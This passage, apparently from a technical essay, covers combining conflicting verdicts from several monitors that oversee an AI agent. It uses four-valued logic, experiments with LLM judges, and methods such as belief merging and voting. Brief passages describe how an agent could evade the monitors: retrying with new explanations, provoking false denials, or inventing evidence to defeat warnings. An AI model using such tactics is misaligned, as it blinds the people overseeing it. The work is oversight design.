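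An oversight system that sends only disputed and unreported claims to reviewers will never catch an error that the monitors share, because the claim gets the value True only or False only. The company also has to check some undisputed claims, using evidence that the monitors didn't see. If 2% of the undisputed verdicts are wrong, checking 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

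## Experiments with language models as judges

The monitors in the file-transfer example are fictional and give clear reports, but real language models may behave differently. In several recent experiments, language models acted as judges, each reading a claim or a transcript and giving a verdict on it. The results bear on two assumptions behind the four-valued record: that a monitor that finds evidence on both sides will report both, and that the value Both is informative about the case.

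### Asking one model to verify and to refute

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), an extended version of a 2025 paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use separate prompts to ask the same model whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. The two answers supply the two bits of the claim's truth value, so yes to both gives Both and no to both gives Neither.

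The experiments used 400 items from GPQA, a set of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on general topics. Each item pairs a question with a proposed answer, which is correct in half the cases. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, plus a smaller model from each family. The tests took place in May 2025 with models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may give quite different rates.

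For comparison, the same six models answered a single true-or-false question about each item. The score in this table is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. When the models answer two questions per item, Both and Neither count as abstentions and are excluded from the score.

| Items and judges | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Share answered, two questions | Both | Neither |
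|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The average gain is about six points, using roughly twice as much time and text. But almost any judge will score better if it can skip the items it finds hard, and the single-question judges had to answer nearly everything. A fairer comparison would let them skip the same number of items, choosing those on which they were least confident. Allen and colleagues argue that language models' confidence scores are too unreliable for this, but they didn't test it in their experiment.

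The gain wasn't universal either. On GPQA, with prompts that included worked examples, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.538 when asked one question and 0.428 when asked two, even though it abstained on half the items. It gave the value "True only" to just 3% of the proposed answers, although half of them were correct.

### Whether Both measures the evidence or the judge

Allen and colleagues also broke down the SimpleQA results by topic, using only the prompts that had instructions to reason step by step and no worked examples. The two GPT models gave the value Both 59.0% of the time, and the two Claude models 19.6%. The items were the same, so the difference must come from the judges or how they respond to the prompt.

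The full results show that the prompt matters a great deal. Averaging the two models in each family gives these rates of Both:

| Items and prompt | GPT models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short prompt | 10% | 4% |
| SimpleQA, step-by-step prompt | 59% | 20% |
| GPQA, short prompt | 13% | 16% |
| GPQA, step-by-step prompt | 53% | 48% |

The gap between the families nearly disappears on GPQA, so it isn't a fixed trait of the models. For GPT-4o alone, the longer prompt raised the rate on SimpleQA from 5.8% to 56.0%.

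A likely reason is that the short prompts only ask whether the answer is correct, or whether the model can refute it, while the step-by-step prompts ask it to argue for one side. The one for verification tells the model that its goal is not to find fault, and the one for refutation tells it to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". A model that argues each side in turn will often conclude both that the answer is correct and that it is incorrect.

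Allen and colleagues interpret Both as a sign that the model's own knowledge is contradictory. That may be true of some items, but the rate of Both rises tenfold with a new prompt, so it can't be a direct measure of what the model knows. It is even less a measure of the evidence, because the benchmarks have an answer key and the judges received no documents to disagree about.

The value Both therefore means something different when it comes from one model's answers to two questions than when it comes from a conflict between a log and a database. An oversight system that accepts Both from either source should record which source produced it. Otherwise, a company that replaces a model or rewrites a prompt could triple the disputes in its review queue without any change in the agent's behavior.

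Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar for refusals. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The prompts had a large effect on how willing the models were to refuse, and a much smaller one on how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. The models were answering requests, not judging claims, but the result suggests a check for monitors. If a new prompt makes a monitor answer "both" more often, designers should find out whether the rate rose only on claims with evidence on both sides or on all claims.

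### A reasoner for drug safety

Allen and colleagues also built a program that reasons from the model's two answers using analytic containment, a relative of Belnap-Dunn logic. Each answer can be true, false or undefined, where "undefined" covers a timeout or a reply that ignores the instructions. An undefined part makes the whole compound claim undefined, so in this logic *A* doesn't entail "*A* or *B*". An oversight system could use the undefined value to distinguish a crashed monitor from a silent one, although no judge in the question-answering tests returned it.

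The demonstration concerns drug safety. The researchers entered 200 facts about particular drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false. The program applied the rules to the facts and inferred 712 further statements. It then prompted GPT-4o to verify and to refute each one.

One false rule is that benzodiazepines are not addictive. Since Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program inferred that Valium is not addictive. The rules therefore supported this statement, while GPT-4o refuted it. The program also inferred, from a correct rule, that Valium is a sedative. GPT-4o confirmed this, and the conflict about addiction didn't affect that conclusion.

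The program found 92 contradictions. There was one for each of the 25 opioids in the collection, because the rules implied that opioids were not addictive. Another 11 concerned beta-blockers, which the rules classified as safe for people with asthma. The program could still reason from the rest of its 940 statements, and the contradictions didn't make everything provable.

The absence of explosion is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program stores each refutation as a separate statement, as in the split of *a* into *a*⁺ and *a*⁻, and a program that only applies if-then rules to facts wouldn't explode anyway. Allen and colleagues call the example "deliberately artificial" and leave a comparison with a classical reasoner on the same answers to future work. The figure of 92 also doesn't show how many false conclusions GPT-4o accepted.

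The demonstration is more convincing as a way to find bad rules. Twenty-five contradictions of the same form, one for each opioid, point to a single faulty rule that a pharmacist could correct in a minute. An oversight system could check company policy the same way, by deriving what the rules imply about past transfers and looking for clusters of conclusions that contradict the monitors' outputs.

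The rules also implied that aspirin is safe for the heart, which GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute. A two-bit record would mark this claim True only and would not show that a second source had been checked and gave no support. The program lists such cases separately.

The run took about 13 minutes. Applying the rules took 0.006 seconds, and calls to GPT-4o took nearly all the rest. In a system of this kind, the logic adds very little time compared with the monitors.

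### Judges that choose a side

In the tests on GPQA and SimpleQA, the judges answered from memory. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives judges written evidence and a label for conflicting evidence. Its main test uses claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that human annotators checked against material from the web. A judge can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. These answers correspond closely to True only, False only, Both and Neither.

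One claim in the benchmark is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The benchmark's label is "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu counted how often judges chose a side on 150 claims with the label "conflicting". The panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and decided by majority. Four newer models judged the claims individually, first with a detailed prompt and then with a neutral one:

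| Judge | Chose a side, detailed prompt | Chose a side, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | not tested |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The detailed prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label by listing four situations that call for it, telling the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and giving three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each. A designer who only adds "conflicting" to a list of permitted answers should therefore expect models like these to fail to apply it to most of the claims that need it.

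It is unclear whether the detailed prompt also produced more false "conflicting" labels, because Xu describes the effect in opposite ways in two places. If the published figures follow the same convention as the rest of their table, the prompt did produce more. For Mistral Small 4, the share of one-sided claims falsely labeled "conflicting" would be 15 percentage points higher under the detailed prompt.

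The judges also sometimes chose a side when evidence was missing. On 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence", the four newer models did so in 8.6% to 28.6% of cases. A four-valued record that relies on such monitors will therefore contain too few Boths and too few Neithers. The logic can preserve a conflict only if a monitor reports it, so when a judge reads both sides and reports only one, the record looks undisputed.

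These error rates depend on the benchmark's labels, which are open to question. Xu had two people independently review 20 claims, and they gave the same label to only 10. Each reviewer picked a few claims where they thought a judge should preserve the conflict, but they picked none of the same ones. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be defensible, such as the panel's answer about face masks, which many readers would agree with.

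### Seeing a conflict and still ignoring it

A judge might choose one side because it overlooked the evidence for the other. To check this, Xu showed each judge the same evidence again in a new conversation. Without mentioning verdicts, Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required an exact quotation for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45, or about two thirds for each. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they wrongly reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

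For the other two models, the test didn't work well enough to support a conclusion. They recognised a conflict in only a little over half of the cases they themselves had called "conflicting", below the 70% minimum Xu had set in advance. Even for the first two, the result proves only that the model could recognise the conflict when asked directly, not that it took account of the conflict while deciding.

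The low rate of false alarms is encouraging after the results on SimpleQA, where some models answered Both on more than half the items when asked for both sides. The demand for quotations is a plausible reason for the difference, since it is harder to invent support for a claim when the words have to appear in a document, but we can't be sure because the tasks and models also differ.

This suggests that a better way to obtain reports is to ask a monitor for the best quotation on each side, instead of one verdict, and set the two bits from those. Xu tested something close to this, in which each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then chose a side on 18% of the conflicting claims, down from 29%, but it also called 20% of the one-sided claims "conflicting", up from 9%. That is 17 fewer errors of the first kind and 11 more of the second.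 The rate of choosing a side on conflicting claims fell from 48% to 39% for gpt-oss-120b, with no increase in false conflicts, and didn't fall for Mistral Small 4.

In that experiment, the judge still made the final decision. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on a conflicting claim, they had just listed evidence for the other side about two thirds of the time. A system that set the bits from the list would keep that evidence, but it would also keep every trivial objection the judge rightly dismissed.

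### The outvoted judge

The panel of three decided by majority, which hid some of the conflicts its members reported. Xu examined 27 of the panel's 28 errors on conflicting claims, leaving out one with an incomplete vote. All three judges chose the same side in 14 of the 27. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to choose.

A four-valued record that took the union of the three reports would have stored Both in those 13 cases, provided the third judge had answered "conflicting". It would not have helped with the 14 unanimous errors.

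Xu tried a rule very similar to that union, under which the panel commits to a side only if no judge votes "conflicting". These are the results:

| | Majority vote | Any "conflicting" vote stops commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims on which the panel chose a side | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Conflicting claims it labelled "conflicting" | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| One-sided claims it judged correctly | 78% | 67% |

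The rule prevents nearly half of the unjustified commitments, but the panel also loses 11 correct verdicts in every 100 one-sided claims. This tradeoff looks much worse when conflicting claims are rare, as in AVeriTeC's development set, where 38 of the 500 claims were conflicting and 427 were one-sided. If the same rates held for 1,000 claims in those proportions, the rule would prevent about seven unjustified commitments and lose about 94 correct verdicts.

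Most of those 94 would go to a reviewer instead of ending in a wrong decision, so the rule is still worth using if an unjustified commitment is more than about 14 times as harmful as a delay.

Confidence scores were little help in identifying the panel's errors. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly judged a one-sided claim. More than half of the wrong choices had a confidence of at least 0.90, so a cut-off high enough to reject them would also reject many correct verdicts.

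### How often safety judges disagree

AVeriTeC consists of claims from public debate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies a task much closer to oversight. The judges read records of AI agents' actions, together with a written safety policy, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". The four main judges were small, inexpensive models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

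Pairs of these models agreed on between 63% (GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini) and 88% (GPT-5.4-mini and Claude) of the same recordings. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini disagreed on 37% of the cases they both judged, so if all four models sent their verdicts to one record, at least those cases would have the value Both.

The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Weng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases for half of their sample from one benchmark, whereas only about a tenth of that benchmark is ambiguous. But raw agreement can make the judges look more consistent than they are. Two judges who each labeled a random 80% of actions safe would still agree 68% of the time.

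Some of the disagreement is unrelated to the agent. Moving a policy's exceptions to a section at the front, without changing their content, altered up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts beyond its normal variation. Weng and colleagues measured that normal variation by repeating an identical prompt, and found that between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of answers differed, depending on the model.

Xu found a larger effect from changing the hosting service. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, received the same prompts on two services, and its verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims. Two copies of one model used as separate monitors could therefore disagree just because they run on different services.

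The standard a judge applies matters more than any of this. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". Two monitors with different thresholds would therefore often disagree, and both could be right by their own standards. As with the two senses of "authorised", the remedy is to give both monitors the same definition or to record their verdicts as separate claims.

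Unstated standards also cause judges to disagree. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge about 350 requests to a chatbot and its replies. The models were fairly close on requests about violence and similar harms, and none called more than 10% of them safe. They differed widely on requests for decisions about people or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Llama 3.3 called 81% of these requests safe, while Gemma 3 called 13% safe and most of the rest "dual use".

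The models also judged each reply on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and whether it gave enough warnings. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies in the second group unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges read the same text and may have understood it the same way, but they disagreed with this standard. A reviewer who was told only that the value was Both would look for a factual error and not find one.

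Nearly all of these measurements concern one-word verdicts such as "safe", which an oversight system should avoid. A narrow claim such as "the file holds customer data" leaves much less room for different standards. Monitors that report on narrow claims might agree far more often than these judges did, but none of the four studies of judges measures this on an agent's actions.

### Monitors of a live agent

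None of the experiments has several independent monitors watch a live agent and send their reports to a four-valued reasoner. The drug-safety program has such a reasoner, but its only monitor is one model, whose output it compares with a fixed list of rules. The AVeriTeC panel has several judges, but they all read the same evidence, and no reasoner uses their verdicts. Weng and colleagues use recordings of real agent behaviour, not live agents, and their judges can't answer "both" or decline to answer.

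Testing with a live agent would add difficulties that recordings can't reproduce. The agent could see that the system had held an action and try again with a different explanation, or learn which monitor is easiest to provoke into a false denial. Reports would arrive at different times, and reviewers would have to clear disputes while new ones came in.

A useful test would feed the same reports to a four-valued reasoner and to simpler rivals, such as a majority vote and a score weighted by each monitor's error rate. It would compare how many harmful actions got through, how many harmless ones the system held, and how many hours the reviewers spent. The test would need to include some company rules that combine several claims. If every decision depended on a single claim, a vote that allowed ties could reach most of the same decisions, and the experiment would be a poor test of the logic.

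## Methods that settle the contradiction instead of keeping it

A four-valued record stores both reports about the recipient and leaves the dispute open. Other methods overrule or set aside some of the same reports so that classical logic is safe to use on the rest. In the file-transfer example, these methods all start with four statements: *a* (from Monitor 1), not-*a* (from Monitor 2), *d* (from Monitors 1 and 3) and not-*l* (from Monitors 1 and 2).

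### What every consistent subset supports

Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, divide contradictory premises into maximal consistent subsets. Each of these is consistent, but adding any premise it leaves out would make it inconsistent. The file-transfer reports have two:

- {*a*, *d*, not-*l*}
- {not-*a*, *d*, not-*l*}

A claim is an inevitable consequence if it follows classically from every such subset, and a weak consequence if it follows from at least one. Here *d* and not-*l* are inevitable consequences, while *a* and not-*a* are only weak consequences. The claim *h* follows from neither subset, so the contradiction doesn't prove that a person approved.

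This removes two oddities of the four-valued tables. "*h* or not-*h*" now follows, so the compliance search finds the file it had missed. "*a* or *h*", which the tables made True only, follows from the subset with *a* but not from the one with not-*a*, so a program that accepts only inevitable consequences doesn't accept this disjunction of a disputed claim and an unreported one.

If monitors report only on simple claims, the inevitable consequences are exactly what follows classically after the program deletes both sides of every dispute. A designer can therefore get them simply by passing the True only and False only claims to an ordinary solver and leaving out the rest.

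The method doesn't choose between the two orders "if authorised, allow" and "if not authorised, block". *Allow* follows from one subset and *block* from the other, so the only inevitable consequence is "allow or block". Rescher and Manor themselves thought there were too few inevitable consequences and too many weak ones, since weak consequences can contradict one another.

There are several compromises. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) discusses five relations of this kind. One of them, Argued consequence, accepts a claim if some subset proves it and none proves its negation. This restores "*a* or *h*", because neither subset proves "not-*a* and not-*h*".

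The results also depend on how a designer enters the reports. Suppose Monitor 3 is silent, so only Monitor 1 reports *d*. If Monitor 1's three reports are separate premises, *d* is still inevitable. If they form one premise, "*a* and *d* and not-*l*", the subset with not-*a* must leave out the whole premise, so *d* is no longer inevitable. *A Variable Occurrence-Centric Framework for Inconsistency Handling* (Salhi, 2025) criticises such methods for ignoring the internal structure of formulas. Its alternative keeps every premise but allows a word to mean different things in different places when consistency requires it. For example, two laboratories may disagree about whether a patient has a "high temperature" because one sets the threshold at 39°C and the other at 40°C. The two senses of "authorised" are a similar case.

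The method also can't take account of majorities, as Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) point out in *Logic Based Merging*, because pooling the premises loses track of their sources. Nine reports of *a* and one of not-*a* give the same two subsets as one report of each.

### Ranking the sources

Rescher and Manor compromised by preferring some subsets to others. One reason to prefer a subset is that its sources are more reliable. Suppose the company trusts the database most, then the action log, then the agent's written reasoning. The program goes through the reports in that order and skips any that contradicts what it has already accepted. It accepts *d* from the database and *a* and not-*l* from the log, and skips Monitor 2's not-*a*. The recipient now counts as authorised.

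*A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024) describes a logic that uses the ranking only after the program derives a contradiction. Until then, the program gives low-ranked sources full weight. If the log had no entry about the recipient, the program would still use Monitor 2's report. It would lose that report if the designers had told it to ignore Monitor 2 on that subject.

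Several sources may share a rank. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues study a rule for this case in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*. The rule compares subsets of the statements at the highest rank where they differ and prefers those that keep the most statements at that rank.

A ranking lets the gateway decide, but the decision may be wrong. If the partner's contract has ended and the log is out of date, the system wrongly sends the file. The company could instead rank reports by content and let any warning overrule any clearance, which gives not-*a*.

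Delgrande, Dubois and Lang argue, in work discussed by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, that ranking newer reports higher is a mistake when the reports describe a world that hasn't changed. If an administrator removed the partner at 14:01, that is a good reason to prefer a reading from 14:02 to one from 14:00. But a copy of an old database entry shouldn't be preferred just because it arrived late. Numerical weights work only if a weight of 0.8 means the same thing for every source. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that this assumption is reasonable for identical sensors but often unrealistic for sources that reason, which would include two different language models rating their own confidence.

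### Merging the reports into one view

Belief merging looks for the situations closest to what all the sources report. In the version that Konieczny and Pino Pérez explain first, the distance between a situation and a source is the smallest number of simple claims we would have to change to satisfy that source. The program adds up the distances and keeps the situations with the lowest total. Here are three of the situations in the file-transfer example (*h* makes no difference to the totals):

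| Situation | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* true, *d* true, *l* false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* false, *d* true, *l* false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* true, *d* false, *l* false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The top two rows tie for the lowest total, so the merged view contains *d* and not-*l* and leaves *a* open. If Monitor 3 also reported that the recipient is authorised, the totals would be 1 and 2, and the merged view would include *a*, because merging takes into account how many monitors support each claim.

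Adding distances favours the majority. Other operators, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez call arbitration operators, are designed to keep every source reasonably satisfied. In their example, four co-owners of a block of flats discuss a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, and building any two of them raises the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent, one wants nothing built, and one wants the court and the car park at the old rent. Adding distances gives all three facilities and higher rent, while arbitration gives either the court or the car park at the old rent.

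None of the owners proposed building just one facility. That is fine when the compromise is between wishes, but a compromise between factual reports could be a situation that every monitor has ruled out. Konieczny and Pino Pérez therefore describe operators that choose only among situations at least one source allows. They compare this to choosing one of the treatments that a patient's doctors recommend, which is better than mixing them.

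### Assuming consistency until a contradiction appears

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, let a program use disjunctive syllogism as long as the claim it relies on isn't contradictory. If the program later finds a contradiction in that claim, it withdraws the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three components of such a logic: rules that always hold, a set of "abnormalities" (often contradictions) that the program assumes are absent, and a strategy for handling any that turn up.

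In the file-transfer example, the program can't infer *h* from "*a* or *h*" and not-*a*, because *a* is contradictory. But it can apply the rule "no customer data, or encrypt", because no monitor disputes *d*. Beall left it to the reasoner to reject contradictions, and an adaptive logic makes that rejection a default. The default doesn't help with *a* itself. If the two rules about allowing and blocking are material conditionals, neither fires.

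The program may have to withdraw a conclusion even when no new report arrives. The encyclopedia gives an example in symbols, which we can turn into a case about approval:

1. The transfer was not automatic.
2. Every transfer is automatic or has a person's approval.
3. The file has a backup label.
4. Every file with a backup label is in the nightly job.
5. Every file in the nightly job goes out automatically.

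The program infers from 1 and 2 that a person approved. It then works through 3, 4 and 5, infers that the transfer was automatic, and finds that this contradicts 1, so it has to withdraw its first conclusion. If the gateway had released the file after the first inference, it would have acted on a conclusion that the program later had to withdraw. A gateway that uses an adaptive logic should therefore wait until the program has checked for such contradictions.

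Adaptive logics and consistent subsets are related. Batens showed in *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms* that all the unranked relations in Rescher and Manor's family are adaptive logics combined with a particular way of reading the premises.

### Recording which report defeats which

A reviewer who settles a dispute usually has a reason for setting one report aside. An argumentation framework, introduced in a paper by Dung, represents such reasons as a list of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack one another and, whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks it back.

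In the file transfer, one argument is that the recipient is authorised because the address is on the approved list. The other is that the recipient isn't authorised because the contract has ended. These arguments attack each other, so a cautious program accepts neither, while a bolder one may accept either but not both. Suppose a clerk then finds a signed renewal of the contract. This gives a third argument, which attacks the one about the ended contract and isn't attacked itself. Even the cautious program now accepts that the recipient is authorised. The renewal shows what was wrong with one report, so the program doesn't need a rule that ranks the log above the agent's reasoning in general.

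In a chapter of *Relevance Logics and other Tools for Reasoning* (2022), edited by Katalin Bimbó, Arieli gives each argument one of four labels: accepted, rejected, undecided or conflicting. Arieli shows that extensions of Belnap-Dunn logic can represent these labels. In one example, one weather site predicts rain at a traveller's destination and another predicts sun. No decision follows if the traveller labels both forecasts undecided, but if both are labelled conflicting, the traveller accepts both provisionally and packs an umbrella and sunglasses.

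A gateway can't both send a file and withhold it, but it can make preparations that take little effort for either outcome, such as encrypting a copy while someone phones the partner. Arieli adds that when conflicting symptoms call for different medical treatments, it may be better to avoid irreversible acts and seek further opinions.

Somebody still has to supply the attacks, because a report that *a* is false doesn't include a reason to distrust the log. If a program extracts the attacks from the agent's text, an invented renewal can defeat a true warning, just as it could get such a warning withdrawn.

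### When a vote creates the contradiction

Voting on one claim can end in a tie but never in a contradiction. Xu's panel of judges, for example, voted on each claim separately. Votes on connected claims are more dangerous. Suppose an agent violates a policy (*v*) exactly when it reads customer data (*p*) and also sends a message outside the company (*q*). Three monitors, each perfectly consistent, report:

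| | *p* | *q* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | true | true | true |
| Monitor 2 | true | false | false |
| Monitor 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Four-valued record | Both | Both | Both |

By majority vote, both conditions for a violation hold but no violation occurred, a contradiction that no single monitor reported. If a designer passes these three results and the definition of *v* to a classical solver, the solver can prove any statement.

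List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In a contract case, for example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges can vote on each condition and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly, and the two methods may give different results.

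List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majorities. No voting procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent and complete individual judgments
- treat all voters alike
- treat all claims alike
- always return a consistent and complete set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them

The four-valued record avoids the problem by giving up consistency. It represents the reports accurately, since the monitors disagree about all three claims, and the tables also give "*p* and *q*" the value Both, in agreement with *v*. List and Pettit considered accepting inconsistent judgments but thought the result would be too irrational to guide action. Belnap-Dunn logic answers part of this objection, because a contradiction no longer entails every claim, but the record still doesn't determine whether the gateway should raise an alarm.

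Every way of getting a definite answer gives up something else. The company can let the votes on *p* and *q* decide, which gives a violation. This is sensible if different monitors are good at detecting different conditions, but it can raise an alarm that no monitor supports. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a majority of three workers accepts each of three conditions for giving up a pay rise, yet all three reject giving it up.

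Requiring a larger majority also restores consistency. With *k* claims, more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the monitors must agree, which means all three for *p*, *q* and *v*. Here the three don't all agree on any claim, so the system would accept none. With 20 claims, more than 95% of the monitors must agree.

*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes another procedure, due to Peleg and Zamir, that takes the claims in a fixed order and holds a vote only when earlier results leave the answer open. If the order is *p*, *q*, *v*, the monitors accept *p* and *q*, and *v* follows without a vote. If the order is *v*, *p*, *q*, they reject *v* and accept *p*, and the program must then reject *q* although two of three monitors accept it. The outcome in this case therefore depends on the order the designer chose.

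List proved that simple majority voting gives a consistent result if the number of voters is odd and they can be lined up so that, for each claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Monitors that differ only in strictness may fit this pattern, but monitors that see different evidence often won't.

Replacing votes with scores doesn't prevent inconsistency. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals the product of their other two estimates. But multiplying the median estimates of the first two quantities gives 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem, so a company that averages its monitors' scores for the probability of harm,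 the size of the harm and the expected loss can expect similar mismatches.

Belief merging always respects the definition of *v*, but the result depends on which claims the program uses to measure distance. If it uses all three, the monitors' views tie with a total distance of 4 each, and *v* stays undecided. If it uses only *p* and *q*, Monitor 1's view has the smallest total distance, and the result is that there is a violation.

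Merging is also open to manipulation. Suppose the agent gets Monitor 2 to deny *p* as well. If we measure distance over all three claims, Monitor 3's view alone then has the smallest total distance, 3, so the merged result is that no violation occurred. The same false report leaves the four-valued record unchanged, because all three claims were already Both. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that few merging operators are safe from sources that misreport to get the result they want.

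### The methods side by side

| Method | Keeps every report | Uses counts or reliability | Restores ordinary inference | Single recommendation on a dispute | Cost as reports grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-valued record | yes | no | no | no | low for checking conditions |
| Maximal consistent subsets | no, only undisputed ones affect the result | no | yes | no | low for simple claims, high with rules |
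| Source priority | no, overrules low-ranked ones | reliability | yes | yes, unless ranks tie | low for simple claims, higher with rules |
| Belief merging | no | counts, sometimes weights | yes | yes, unless totals tie | high in general |
| Adaptive logic | yes | no | yes, except for disputed claims | no | high, and conclusions may change |
| Argumentation | yes, with reasons | only through the attacks | within each argument | if the attacks settle it | low for the cautious version, often high for others |
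| Majority vote | no | counts | only if the results are consistent | yes, unless votes tie | low |

Computing time rises mainly because of rules that connect claims. The number of maximal consistent subsets can double with every independent dispute, so 20 disputes can produce more than a million. *Disjunctive Merging* finds that merging operators that select subsets of the pooled statements do poorly on computing time, logical properties and resistance to manipulation.

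A company can use the four-valued record together with the other methods by storing the reports first and settling disputes later. This is most useful when it may need to settle the same dispute again. Suppose a merge accepts *a* because the log and the database agree, and the company then learns that both copied an old partner list. If it kept the reports, it can correct the mistake by counting the two as one source and running the merge again, which it couldn't do with only the merged view. It can also settle one dispute differently for different decisions, for example by treating any warning as decisive before a file leaves the company but trusting the log for an internal copy.

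The two bits per claim are enough to find consistent subsets of simple reports. Most of the other methods need the full reports with the monitors' names, which the system already keeps to handle corrections. Argumentation also needs the monitors' reasons. The four values then summarize the reports and show which claims need settling.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) follows this order, though without four-valued logic. Several language models independently list the errors in a long piece of reasoning, giving the step, the severity and a quotation for each. Another model then consolidates the lists, or a moderator runs a debate that also records dissenting views. On a benchmark of errors in competition mathematics, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, for 8% to 16% of the cost of using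 Opus. The comparison is with single judges, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from collecting the verdicts independently.

The four values are most useful as such a summary when many claims feed into many rules and only a few of the claims are in dispute. In the file-transfer example, the program can use *d* and not-*l* immediately and apply a slower method only to *a*.
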